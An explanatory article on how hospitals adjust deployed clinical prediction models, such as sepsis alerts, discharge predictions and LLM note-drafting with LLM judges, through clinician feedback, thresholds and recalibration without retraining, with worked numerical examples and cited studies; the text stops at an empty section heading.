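# Adjusting clinical AI with clinicians' feedback, without retraining

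## Clinical prediction models and what can be changed without retraining

A clinical prediction model turns a patient's data into a risk estimate, a class or a recommendation. Hospitals use these models to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, read scans and draft clinical advice. Developers fit a model's weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts, to the records of past patients. Retraining means refitting those weights. It includes fine-tuning, which starts from the existing weights and refits them to a more specific set of records. A fixed model is one in daily use whose weights nobody refits.

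Clinicians can still change what a fixed model does. A doctor can reject its output for one patient, or correct a wrong entry so that the software recalculates the risk. A ward can ask the hospital to issue alerts only at higher scores. Adjustments are changes like these, which follow from clinicians' feedback and do not change the model's weights. A one-case adjustment affects only the current patient, while a lasting adjustment also affects later patients.

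### From a patient's data to a decision

Sepsis is organ dysfunction that follows an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk. Suppose a 67-year-old woman has pneumonia. A nurse records her temperature, heart rate and blood pressure, and the laboratory reports her blood count. Software turns these entries into features, which are inputs in the form the model requires, such as her latest heart rate or the change in her kidney function since admission. The model uses its fixed weights to combine the features into a risk of 0.22. The system raises an alert because this risk is above 0.15, the threshold the hospital has set. A doctor then examines her and decides whether to take blood cultures and start antibiotics.

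The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the US health-records company Epic Systems, runs through the same steps at hundreds of American hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists the features of its second version: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication, procedures and earlier use of care. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Before the study, staff at Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group where Dutta and colleagues tested the model, retrained a local copy on about 250,000 hospital encounters. During the study they ran it as a fixed model, with the version, training parameters and calibration unchanged.

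### Measuring the alerts

A hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, illustrates the standard measures. The system raises an alert for 135 patients, and 40 of those alerts are correct.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the system raises an alert (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises no alert (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (40 of 135, or 29.6%). Even with this sensitivity and specificity, a doctor on this ward answers between two and three false alerts for each correct one.

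The positive predictive value is low largely because sepsis is rare. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains that sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the condition, and specificity only from those who do not, so changing the ratio of the two groups, with nothing else altered, affects neither measure. It does change the positive predictive value. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 14%.

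Real sepsis alerts tend to perform worse than the invented ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that used the second version of the Epic model. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, and positive predictive value at those thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%. These figures leave out some of the earliest cases because the researchers, on the developer's advice, discarded first-hour scores for patients without a blood count. This excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis encounters, depending on the site. At one threshold that Dutta and colleagues examined, sensitivity was 82.4%, close to the invented ward's, but only 11.4% of flagged encounters involved sepsis.

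Such numbers depend on the unit of counting and the definition of sepsis. The invented ward counts each patient once, whereas a real system scores the same patient many times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospitalisation and about 4% per prediction for the same model. Among the 198,494 encounters in Boston, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 sepsis cases under the definition most common in research and 2,366 under one based on US hospital quality reporting. When a clinician marks an alert as false, the model may have worked as trained, and the clinician may be disagreeing with the definition of sepsis it was trained on.

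Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Suppose the 135 patients with alerts had an average predicted risk of 30%. The model would then have predicted about 40 sepsis cases, and 40 occurred, so its predictions for this group are accurate on average. If the average had been 60%, the model would have predicted 81 cases, about twice as many as occurred. The model could rank the patients from highest to lowest risk in the same order either way.

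Discrimination concerns that order. It is the extent to which patients with the condition receive higher scores than patients without it. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show that discrimination can stay the same while calibration becomes very poor. They take a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and divide all its probabilities by 100. The AUROC does not change, but even a woman at extreme risk would now be advised against advanced surgery. The Epic score has a milder form of this problem,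 since a score of 60 at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

### Where feedback can act

Each step between the patient's data and the doctor's decision offers a place for clinicians' feedback.

| Step | What a clinician's feedback can change | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A wrong or missing entry, such as a mistyped blood pressure | One case |
| Features | The value of an input, or of an intermediate finding that the model predicts on the way to its output | One case |
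| Score | Its calibration, a single term of the model, or a small second model on top | Lasting |
| Threshold | The score at which the system raises an alert | Lasting |
| Alert | Who receives it, and how long repeats stay silent | Usually lasting |
| Decision | Acceptance or override of the output | One case, unless the system stores the correction and consults it later |

A clinician overrides the model by rejecting or replacing its output for one patient. If the doctor decides that the woman with pneumonia does not have sepsis and dismisses the alert, this changes only her care. Another patient with the same data would still score 0.22. Raising the threshold, by contrast, affects every later patient, including those no clinician had in mind when asking for the change.

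Setting a threshold is a clinical judgement. Van Calster and colleagues argue that hospitals should derive the threshold from the harms of each kind of error. In their calculation for the ovarian model, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour correctly treated. Clinicians from different countries, asked what they would accept, gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Using their answers to set the threshold can change which patients are classed as high risk without changing the model's weights.

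### The Deakin review

Earlier surveys of human-in-the-loop machine learning, the general name for methods that build human judgement into a model's development or use, covered its whole life. Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, for instance, found people at work in preparing data, in modelling, and in evaluating and refining the result. A review from Deakin University in Australia, published in March 2026, concentrates on what happens after a hospital has put the model into use. Its authors, Das, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare*, first separate feedback that leads to retraining from feedback that does not. Within the second group they distinguish override from what they call moderation, a structured and logged way for clinicians to steer the system, and they divide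 moderation by the place where the clinician acts:

- *Output moderation*: an expert reviews the prediction, with an explanation of how the model reached it, and adjusts it before anyone acts on it.
- *Input moderation*: an expert raises or lowers the importance of a feature, or supplies an extra input.
- *Internal moderation*: an expert changes settings inside the system, such as decision thresholds, limits on feature weights or calibration settings, while the learned weights stay fixed.

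The scheme is useful for showing where adjustments can be made, but it does not sort them by how long they last. Output moderation affects one patient, while internal moderation may affect one or thousands, depending on whether the new threshold stays in force. None of the three categories includes storing past corrections that the system can use for later patients. Output moderation is also similar to an override, since both end with a clinician replacing a prediction, but moderation adds the explanation, the fixed procedure and the record.

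All of the moderation schemes are proposals. Das and colleagues illustrate them with diagrams and say that a prospective evaluation in deployment is pending. Their systematic search found little earlier work to build on. On 30 June 2025 they searched Scopus and PubMed for studies published since 2020 and found 3,466 records, or 3,012 after removing duplicates. They read 1,630 articles in full and judged 15 eligible. Five of these used feedback to retrain a model, for tasks such as predicting survival from COVID-19 or detecting an abnormal heart rhythm in children. The other ten relied on override, and none used moderation as the review defines it.

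The count of ten may not be exact. The inclusion criteria required a human expert to modify the model's variables, but the review describes several of the override studies as systems in which clinicians inspect an explanation and make the final decision themselves. The review's comparison table also lists one override study, on heart disease risk, as "clinician-guided retraining", which would place it in the other group.

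That table also limits what can be concluded about benefits. For each of the 15 studies, it gives accuracy, AUROC, sensitivity, specificity, a success rate or fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour. It includes no measure of trust and no patient outcomes, though individual studies may have measured more than the table records. The override group includes a tuberculosis model with an accuracy of 99.1%, but that figure does not show whether clinicians' corrections improved anything. Das and colleagues count clinicians' trust among the advantages of override, but the figures they tabulate cannot support that claim. They call for controlled studies that measure workload, decision quality and clinical outcomes.

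### Cases on the boundary

Some changes leave the original weights alone and still involve fitting something to data. Recalibration is the commonest. In its logistic form an analyst takes the model's predicted risk *p* and computes a new risk *q* from

logit(*q*) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The analyst estimates only two numbers from recent patients. The intercept *a* moves all risks up or down, and the slope *b* spreads them out or pulls them closer together. With *b* = 1 and *a* = −0.69, everyone's odds of sepsis halve, and the hypothetical patient's risk drops from 22% to about 12%. If the hospital left its threshold at 0.15, she would no longer trigger an alert. Recalibration does not refit the model's own weights, so it counts as adjustment whenever clinicians' feedback prompts it or supplies the confirmed cases.

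Recalibrating a model's output can correct risks that are uniformly too high, too extreme or distorted along the scale, but it cannot correct errors specific to particular kinds of patient, a limit that *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) states formally. For example, a frail man whose infection produces no fever and a woman whose heart is racing from pain after surgery might both score 0.22, although his true risk is 40% and hers is 4%. Any formula that takes only the score as input must give them the same new number. Correcting such errors requires retraining, or information that the model lacks. The paper also warns that analysts must check a recalibrated model on new patients, because the errors it was fitted to remove disappear automatically on the data used for the update.

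A hospital can also train a small model to adjust the fixed model's output. Isotonic regression, for example, replaces the two-number formula with a rising curve of any shape. According to *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), it can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, and it leaves the model's ranking unchanged. A second model that also uses other facts about the patient, such as recent surgery, could separate the two patients above, but it would need many confirmed cases and its own validation. Although the original model stays fixed, the hospital has trained a new part of the system, and the larger that part is, the harder it is to call the whole an adjustment.

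Hand-editing coefficients is the reverse case, because it changes the model's weights without fitting them to data. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes tools that let experts redraw parts of a generalised additive model, whose score is the sum of a separate curve for each input. If the predicted risk falls at very high temperatures, which makes no clinical sense, a doctor can flatten that part of the curve. If retraining means fitting on data, this is a lasting adjustment without retraining. However, it produces a model that no one has validated, and it is practical only when the model is simple enough for a person to read. The paper also distinguishes feedback about specific cases from feedback about general principles. Editing a curve requires a general principle, but most overrides concern one case.

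### Why hospitals leave the weights alone, and what they give up

Retraining creates a new model. The hospital must validate it, integrate it and track it as a separate version, and it may raise regulatory questions. Das and colleagues add that updates usually arrive too late for urgent clinical needs, that expert labels are scarce, and that inconsistent or biased feedback can damage a model that learns from it. They also cite catastrophic forgetting, in which a model fitted to new cases loses its ability to handle older ones. In their review, they draw these arguments from the wider literature and do not measure how often each problem occurs in hospitals.

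Reviewing alerts produces few labels. On the invented ward, doctors who reviewed every alert would label 135 cases, 40 of them as sepsis, but would learn nothing about the ten patients the system missed. The Boston hospitals trained their local copy on about 250,000 encounters. A few hundred corrections are little data for refitting a model of that size, though they may be enough to show that a threshold is badly set.

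*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), a paper from outside medicine, weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes, using forecasts of how the current and future models will perform. A hospital could do the same, although a missed sepsis case is much harder to price than a bad loan. Changes that leave the weights alone still need checks. Das and colleagues warn that changing thresholds or other internal settings can make a system perform differently from how it did in validation.

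A model that is not retrained keeps its underlying error, as the first version of the Epic sepsis model shows. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pools results from 922,754 patients or encounters and reports an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the developer's range of 0.76 to 0.83. An AUROC of 0.65 means that in about a third of random pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient without sepsis had the higher score. The studies used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. Changing the threshold changes the mix of missed cases and false alerts, but not the order in which the model ranks patients.

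Replacing the model did change how patients were ranked. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, with the old one running silently in the background. The second version had the higher AUROC at every site. With thresholds set for 60% sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The second version is a different type of model, built to address earlier criticisms of the first, and each site had fine-tuned it on local records, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of retraining. It does give a sense of the improvement that moving thresholds or recalibrating the old scores could not have achieved. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

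## How clinicians' feedback is collected

Even if a hospital doesn't retrain a model, it needs to find out where the model goes wrong, and the clinicians who use it are often the first to notice. Chen and colleagues distinguish between learning from experts by asking them to label chosen cases and learning by observing their work. A log of dismissed alerts relies only on observation and takes almost none of a doctor's time. A review panel takes far longer but produces explanations that a log cannot.

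| Channel | What the clinician does | What the system or team records | Cost in time | Adjustment it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and dismiss log | Confirms or closes an alert | The choice, the user and the time | A click or two | Override of this case; review of the threshold |
| Reason code | Picks a reason from a list | A category | One more click | Changes to who receives the alert, and when |
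| Free-text comment | Types an explanation | A sentence or fragment | Some typing | Repair of a faulty alert rule |
| Rating | Marks an answer or draft as good or bad | A score | A click | Choice between prompts |
| Edit to a draft | Rewrites the text before signing it | Both versions | The correction itself | Correction of this note; changes to the prompt |
| Structured correction | Enters the error, the right value and the reason in separate fields | A labelled correction | Several entries | Recalculation for this patient; a stored correction for later ones |
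| Scheduled panel review | Goes through a set of cases with the technical team | Comments on each case | Regular meetings | Changes to thresholds, alert rules and inputs |

In this table, a prompt is the set of written instructions a language model receives with each task. Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights.

### Four reasons for one dismissal

Suppose the doctor treating the 67-year-old woman with pneumonia receives the sepsis alert at a risk of 0.22 and clicks "dismiss". The log contains the patient's record number, the doctor's name, the time and the word "dismiss". At least four different situations could have led to the dismissal.

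| Reason | The patient's situation | Useful adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | She has pneumonia without organ dysfunction | Count the alert as false when reviewing the threshold |
| Already known | She has sepsis and is receiving antibiotics | Silence the alert once treatment has begun |
| Too early | She is developing sepsis but has no sign the doctor can check | Delay the alert, or let the doctor pause it |
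| Too busy | She may have sepsis, but the doctor is resuscitating someone else | Repeat the alert later or send it to a colleague |

Clinicians dismiss alerts for several reasons, and only disagreement with the alert is evidence that the score was too high. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five resident doctors and five nurses in Chicago who used the first version of Epic's sepsis model. These clinicians dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, alerts for patients already under evaluation for sepsis, and alerts that interrupted urgent care. Some dismissed an alert because they were not on the patient's primary team. They could not reopen the alert screen after closing it, even if they changed their minds after examining the patient. Ten interviews can establish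 that these reasons exist, but not how common each one is.

Doctors sometimes dismiss correct alerts as well as false ones, which matters when an analyst uses the log to judge the model. On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the system raised 135 alerts, of which 40 were correct. Suppose the doctors dismissed all 95 false alerts and dismissed ten correct ones because those patients were already on antibiotics. An analyst who counted every dismissal as a false alert would calculate a positive predictive value of 22% (30 of 135) instead of 29.6% (40 of 135). The hospital might then raise a threshold that needed no change and miss patients as a result.

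### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. When TREWS raises an alert, the doctor opens a page in the health record that lists the patient's measurements, with a star beside those that most influenced the score. The doctor then confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert, or, if it is too early to decide, pauses it until more information is available.

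*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports an unusually high response rate to sepsis alerts from TREWS. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within one hour and 73% within three. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. According to Henry and colleagues, most alert systems get a response to between 6% and 45% of alerts or need dedicated staff to answer them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because acknowledging an alert is different from entering an evaluation.

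Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses, who gave some reasons for the difference. Their hospital had previously used a simple rule-based sepsis alert. One doctor called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. With TREWS, the developers came to staff meetings, answered questions sent through a feedback button, and let clinicians adapt the alert's sensitivity to their own patients. All 20 interviewees worked at one community hospital, and Henry and colleagues warn that TREWS may not be received as warmly at other hospitals. The study's author affiliations also include Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS.

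In response to feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, the developers made TREWS wait for an indicator of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. Doctors wanted to verify alerts at the bedside and tended to reject predictions that came before any visible sign. This changed the alert rule for every later patient without retraining, but it gave up some of the early warning that the score could have provided. The team also refined the model itself during its first months in the emergency department, and TREWS's risk method learns from clinicians' behaviour over time, so nobody can credit the system's results to adjustments alone.

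Even with a pause button, the log did not reliably show who had sepsis. Of the alerts that clinicians evaluated within three hours, 2,463 were for patients who met the criteria for sepsis and went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). They were more likely to do so when the patient lacked key symptoms, which fits the "too early" explanation, and during evening and night shifts, which fits "too busy". Clinicians also confirmed sepsis in 10,644 patients, about half of whom did not meet the criteria that researchers later applied to the records. Some of those patients may have had a condition that resembles sepsis, and others may have had sepsis that the criteria missed.

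The best-known study of patient outcomes, published by Adams and colleagues in 2022, covered more than 764,000 encounters at the five hospitals. Patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. This was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, and clinicians more readily confirm alerts for patients with obvious symptoms, so part of the difference may reflect which patients they acted on.

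TREWS has since spread well beyond Johns Hopkins. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced in September that thirteen of its hospitals were using Bayesian Health's sepsis software and that more would follow. On 30 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration found the company's sepsis device substantially equivalent to one already on the market (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026).

### Reason codes and free-text comments

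A reason code can separate the four kinds of dismissal with one click, if the list offers the right choices. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and primary care doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%). They chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" in 283 overrides, "will review chart" in 188 and "will discuss with patient" in 179. So in almost nine out of ten overrides, the doctor recorded a next step without saying whether the advice was right. The override count alone would have made the alert look much worse than it does when the reasons are included.

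Lists of override reasons can also collect almost no useful feedback. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) analysed about 4.2 million overridden medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Users selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3% they selected "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. They typed a comment for fewer than one override in 200, and an intelligible comment for only about one in a thousand. The other comments, 68% of the total, were meaningless text such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", presumably because many users typed whatever would get them past the box.

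Doctors commented more often on the blood-pressure alert, writing 98 comments, or about one for every eight overrides. Some wrote that another doctor was responsible for the patient's blood pressure, or that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. Others disagreed with the advice or complained that the alert disrupted their work. A hospital can act directly on the first two kinds of comment, by sending the alert to the responsible doctor or by excluding patients with a recorded intolerance.

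Clinicians' complaints can reveal problems even when they aren't meant as reports. *Cranky Comments* (Aaron et al., 2019) used the free-text comments that clinicians typed when overriding alerts to find faulty alert rules. Such a rule is a set of conditions written by people, such as "if the patient takes drug A and has condition B, show this warning". It has no learned weights, so fixing it means rewriting the conditions, with no retraining. The same approach can help with a clinical prediction model, because rules determine when its score becomes an alert and who sees it.

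*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists several faults that a clinician's comment could reveal. One alert, meant to make doctors check the medicines a patient takes at home, appears when a doctor opens that task before the pharmacist has finished the first part. Another prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, but it appears when the patient's problem list includes a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for admission. A high override rate might draw attention to either alert, but working out what to repair requires knowing what the doctor or nurse was doing when it appeared, which a short comment can explain.

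Free text also lets clinicians raise objections that a menu leaves out. Chen and colleagues point out that an expert may conclude that no model is appropriate for the setting. A doctor can write that in a comment box or raise it at a meeting, but a list of reasons for dismissing one alert offers no way to say that the alert shouldn't exist.

### Ratings, edits and structured corrections

Language models that draft notes or answer medical questions produce paragraphs, many of which are partly right, so doctors need more options than "confirm" and "dismiss". A rating, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of five, reduces the doctor's opinion to one number. If doctors rate the output of two versions of a prompt on similar cases, the average ratings can help a hospital choose between them, but the hospital can't tell from a low score whether a draft was false, incomplete or just too long. Rating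 is also a separate task that doesn't help the current patient, so the results depend heavily on which doctors bother to respond.

Doctors' edits provide feedback without an extra task, because doctors have to correct a note anyway before signing it. For example, an AI scribe drafts a clinical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. The doctor told a man to seek emergency care if his chest pain returned, but the draft leaves this out, so she adds it and signs. The technical team can then compare the two versions to see what was missing. Her edit corrects only that note, but if other doctors keep adding similar sentences, the team can change the prompt to ask for follow-up instructions in all later notes.

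A comparison of the AI's draft with the signed version is harder to interpret when the doctor changes nothing. The draft may have been correct, or the doctor may have signed it without noticing an omission. Many edits also concern style, so a team that counts changed words will treat a rephrased greeting and a corrected drug dose as similar unless someone sorts the edits first.

In a structured correction, the clinician specifies what went wrong. For a sepsis alert, the clinician might enter which input was wrong, what the value should be, and whether the problem concerns only this patient or all similar patients. The software can use a corrected blood pressure immediately to recalculate the patient's risk. The answer about similar patients gives the hospital a reason to consider a wider change, which simply dismissing the alert does not. Structured corrections add work for the clinician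 at the moment of decision, often when several other patients are waiting.

### Weekly review at Hartford HealthCare

Clinicians can also give feedback in scheduled reviews, away from the bedside. Hartford HealthCare, a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut, uses models that estimate each inpatient's chance of dying, needing intensive care or going home within the next one or two days. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the technical team built and introduced these models. From the second half of 2021, four senior physicians at the largest hospital tested the software on five medical units. Each week they reviewed their patients' predictions and wrote a comment on each, and the clinical and technical teams met to discuss the results.

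The comments gave the reasons for errors, while an override log would only have counted them. When a patient had a high predicted chance of discharge but was not ready to leave, the physician wrote down why, and the technical team looked for a way to account for it. The team added inputs that measure change over time and revised how the software filled in missing values. It also began to extract every daily reading of an agitation score instead of only the latest one. The model has to be retrained before it can use a new input, so most of what the reviews produced went into retraining.

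One request from the medical team led to a change without retraining. The software marks a patient in green when the predicted chance of discharge passes a threshold, initially 0.5 for both the 24-hour and the 48-hour prediction. After three months of use, the medical staff asked to see more potential discharges and accepted that more of the marks would be wrong. The team lowered the thresholds to 0.25 and 0.4, respectively. On test data from the main hospital, the share of actual discharges that the software marked rose from 59.8% to 74.6%, while positive predictive value fell from 69.8% to 62.1%. For every 1,000 patients who went home within 48 hours, there were about 148 more correct marks and 197 more false ones. This trade-off was reasonable for discharge planning, where a false mark leads staff to do some unnecessary preparation, but a similar one for a risky treatment would need a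 much stronger case.

Hartford also had structured judgements that required no new work, because doctors and nurses already entered an expected discharge date for every patient at daily rounds. These entries cover patients the model did not mark, who are missing from an alert log.

Na and colleagues estimate that the software shortened hospital stays by 0.67 days per patient. They compared 15 units that had fully adopted it with 12 that had not, assuming that stays in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The estimate covers the whole programme, including the predictions, the training and the closer attention to discharge, so it cannot show how much the weekly comments or the lower thresholds contributed.

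### Language models as judges

Doctors cannot read everything that language models now write in hospitals. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti et al., 2026) cites one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers therefore use a second language model as a judge. Clinicians write a rubric (a list of criteria such as accuracy and completeness) and rate a modest number of examples. Developers calibrate the judge against those ratings, then use it to score thousands of texts that no clinician has rated.

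The judge can rank texts very differently from the people it replaces. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which one judge stood in for a panel of experts who rated clinical texts. The substitution changed the winner in 41.7% of the comparisons between two texts. If the panel had a preference in every pair, a coin toss would have changed it in 50%. A hospital that used this judge to choose between two prompts could easily have picked the one its own experts liked less. The figure applies to one judge and does not show how many pairs were close enough for experts to disagree among themselves.

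Judges have particular trouble with missing information. In one experiment that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, researchers removed a fact from a clinical note and tested whether judges could tell the shortened note from the original. Judges of eight different designs did little better than chance, although they detected added or altered facts well. A judge would therefore probably pass the scribe's note that left out the warning about chest pain, an omission that an attentive doctor would have corrected. Telling the judge to check for completeness did not solve the problem. Detection partly recovered only when the judge checked each fact in the transcript against the note.

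Overall agreement with clinicians can hide such failures. If five of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes all five and wrongly fails five safe ones still agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes, but it catches none of the unsafe ones. Similarly, in an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine, the judges agreed with physicians when they scored safety on a graded scale. When asked for a simple pass or fail, however, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The wording of a judge's instructions also matters. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

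An AI judge's errors have wider consequences when a team uses its scores to choose a prompt. If developers try 50 prompts and keep the one with the highest score, they make a lasting adjustment without retraining, but clinicians may have contributed only the rubric and the examples. The search also favours prompts whose faults the judge overlooks. In one study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, and by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from a different model family. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

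Judges can still help decide which drafts clinicians should read first, but a judge cannot refer a draft if it fails to detect the error. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore propose that clinicians also review a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed, without knowing its verdict. Yet in a review of 49 healthcare studies that used such judges, 13 involved no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three experts.

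## Changing thresholds, alert rules and calibration

When clinicians complain that too many alerts are false, the quickest response is to raise the threshold. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, which can't be inferred from complaints about false alarms.

### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

Suppose a patient's risk of sepsis is *p*. If the system raises an alert and she does not have sepsis, the false alarm has a cost, *C*_FP, which includes the doctor's time, blood tests and perhaps unnecessary antibiotics. If the system stays silent and she does have sepsis, the miss has a cost, *C*_FN, which is the harm of late treatment. On average, an alert costs (1 − *p*) · *C*_FP and silence costs *p* · *C*_FN. An alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

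*p* · *C*_FN > (1 − *p*) · *C*_FP, which rearranges to *p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10, which Van Calster and colleagues used for ovarian tumours. The sepsis threshold of 0.15 implies that a miss is as bad as about 5.7 false alarms, whether or not anyone at the hospital intended that ratio.

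Now suppose the doctors on the invented ward of 1,000 patients complain about their 95 false alerts, and the hospital considers a higher threshold.

| | Threshold 0.15 | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 135 | 70 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 32 |
| False alerts | 95 | 38 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 29.6% | 45.7% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 64% |

The higher threshold removes 57 false alarms and adds eight misses, so it is better only if a miss is less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm (57 / 8 = 7.1). If a miss is five times as bad, the weighted total of errors falls from the equivalent of 145 false alarms to 128. If it is ten times as bad, the total rises from 195 to 218.

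The formula works only if the predicted risks are calibrated. The 65 patients who would lose their alerts all had predicted risks above 15%, so about ten or more would be expected to have sepsis, but only eight did. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, but if it persisted over several months, the hospital should correct the scores before debating the threshold.

The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. Each one probably does more harm as their number grows, because doctors who see many false alarms may start to ignore correct alerts too.

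Complaints about false alarms reflect only one side of this tradeoff, because doctors see all 95 false alerts but get no message about the ten patients the system missed. After the change, positive predictive value would rise and complaints would probably fall, but eight more patients with sepsis would get no alert and so would not appear in the alert log. Whoever decides on the threshold therefore needs the outcomes of patients who had no alert, which someone has to look up in their records.

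Staff at Hartford HealthCare asked for lower thresholds, but a missed discharge is easy to see because the patient goes home without having been marked. Staff are much less likely to connect a late sepsis diagnosis with an alert that never appeared.

### Suppression, snoozing and subgroup thresholds

A hospital can also reduce alerts by leaving the threshold alone and changing the rules that decide when a high score becomes an alert.

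A suppression rule silences alerts for patients who meet a stated condition. Suppose 40 of the ward's 135 alerts concern patients who are already on antibiotics. Of these, 28 are false and 12 are correct, but doctors are already treating sepsis in ten of the 12. A rule that silences alerts for anyone on antibiotics removes 38 unnecessary alerts. It also silences the alerts for two patients who were taking antibiotics for a minor infection and have since developed sepsis. Positive predictive value barely changes, from 29.6% to 29.5% (28 of 95), so a hospital that looked only at this measure would notice neither the benefit nor the harm. A narrower rule that requires a recorded diagnosis of sepsis as well as antibiotics would keep the alerts for those two patients.

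Snoozing silences repeat alerts for a fixed time. Suppose a doctor examines the 67-year-old woman with pneumonia at 10:00, finds no organ dysfunction and snoozes her alert for eight hours. At 14:00 her blood pressure falls and her risk rises from 0.22 to 0.60, but no alert appears until 18:00. The Epic model calculates a score every 15 minutes, so an eight-hour snooze would cover 32 scores. The hospital can limit the danger by ending the snooze early if the score passes a second, higher threshold. It also needs to decide whether one doctor's snooze should silence the alert for colleagues on the next shift, who may never have seen it.

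Subgroup thresholds apply different cut-offs to different kinds of patient. Surgeons might ask for a threshold of 0.30 after operations, because pain and inflammation raise the heart rate and cause false alerts. But under the cost formula, two patients with the same true risk and the same consequences of error should have the same threshold, even if one is from a group with many false alarms. A separate threshold makes sense if the consequences differ or if the model overstates the group's risk. If the model overstates the risk, recalibrating the group's scores is more direct and also corrects the number that doctors see.

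Overall figures can hide harm to a small group. Suppose six surgical patients on the ward have sepsis, all six have alerts, and three score between 0.15 and 0.30. The new threshold removes half the group's correct alerts, but sensitivity for the whole ward falls only from 80% to 74%.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) uses intensive-care data to examine a method that lists the outcomes it cannot rule out for each patient: death, survival or both. The method adjusts its cut-offs so that the list includes the true outcome for a chosen share of patients. With one cut-off for all deaths and another for all survivors, the list included death for 0% and 1.5% of the patients in two databases who died despite a low predicted risk. With separate cut-offs for each combination of risk group and outcome, it included death for 92% and 89% of them.

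### Recalibrating the scores

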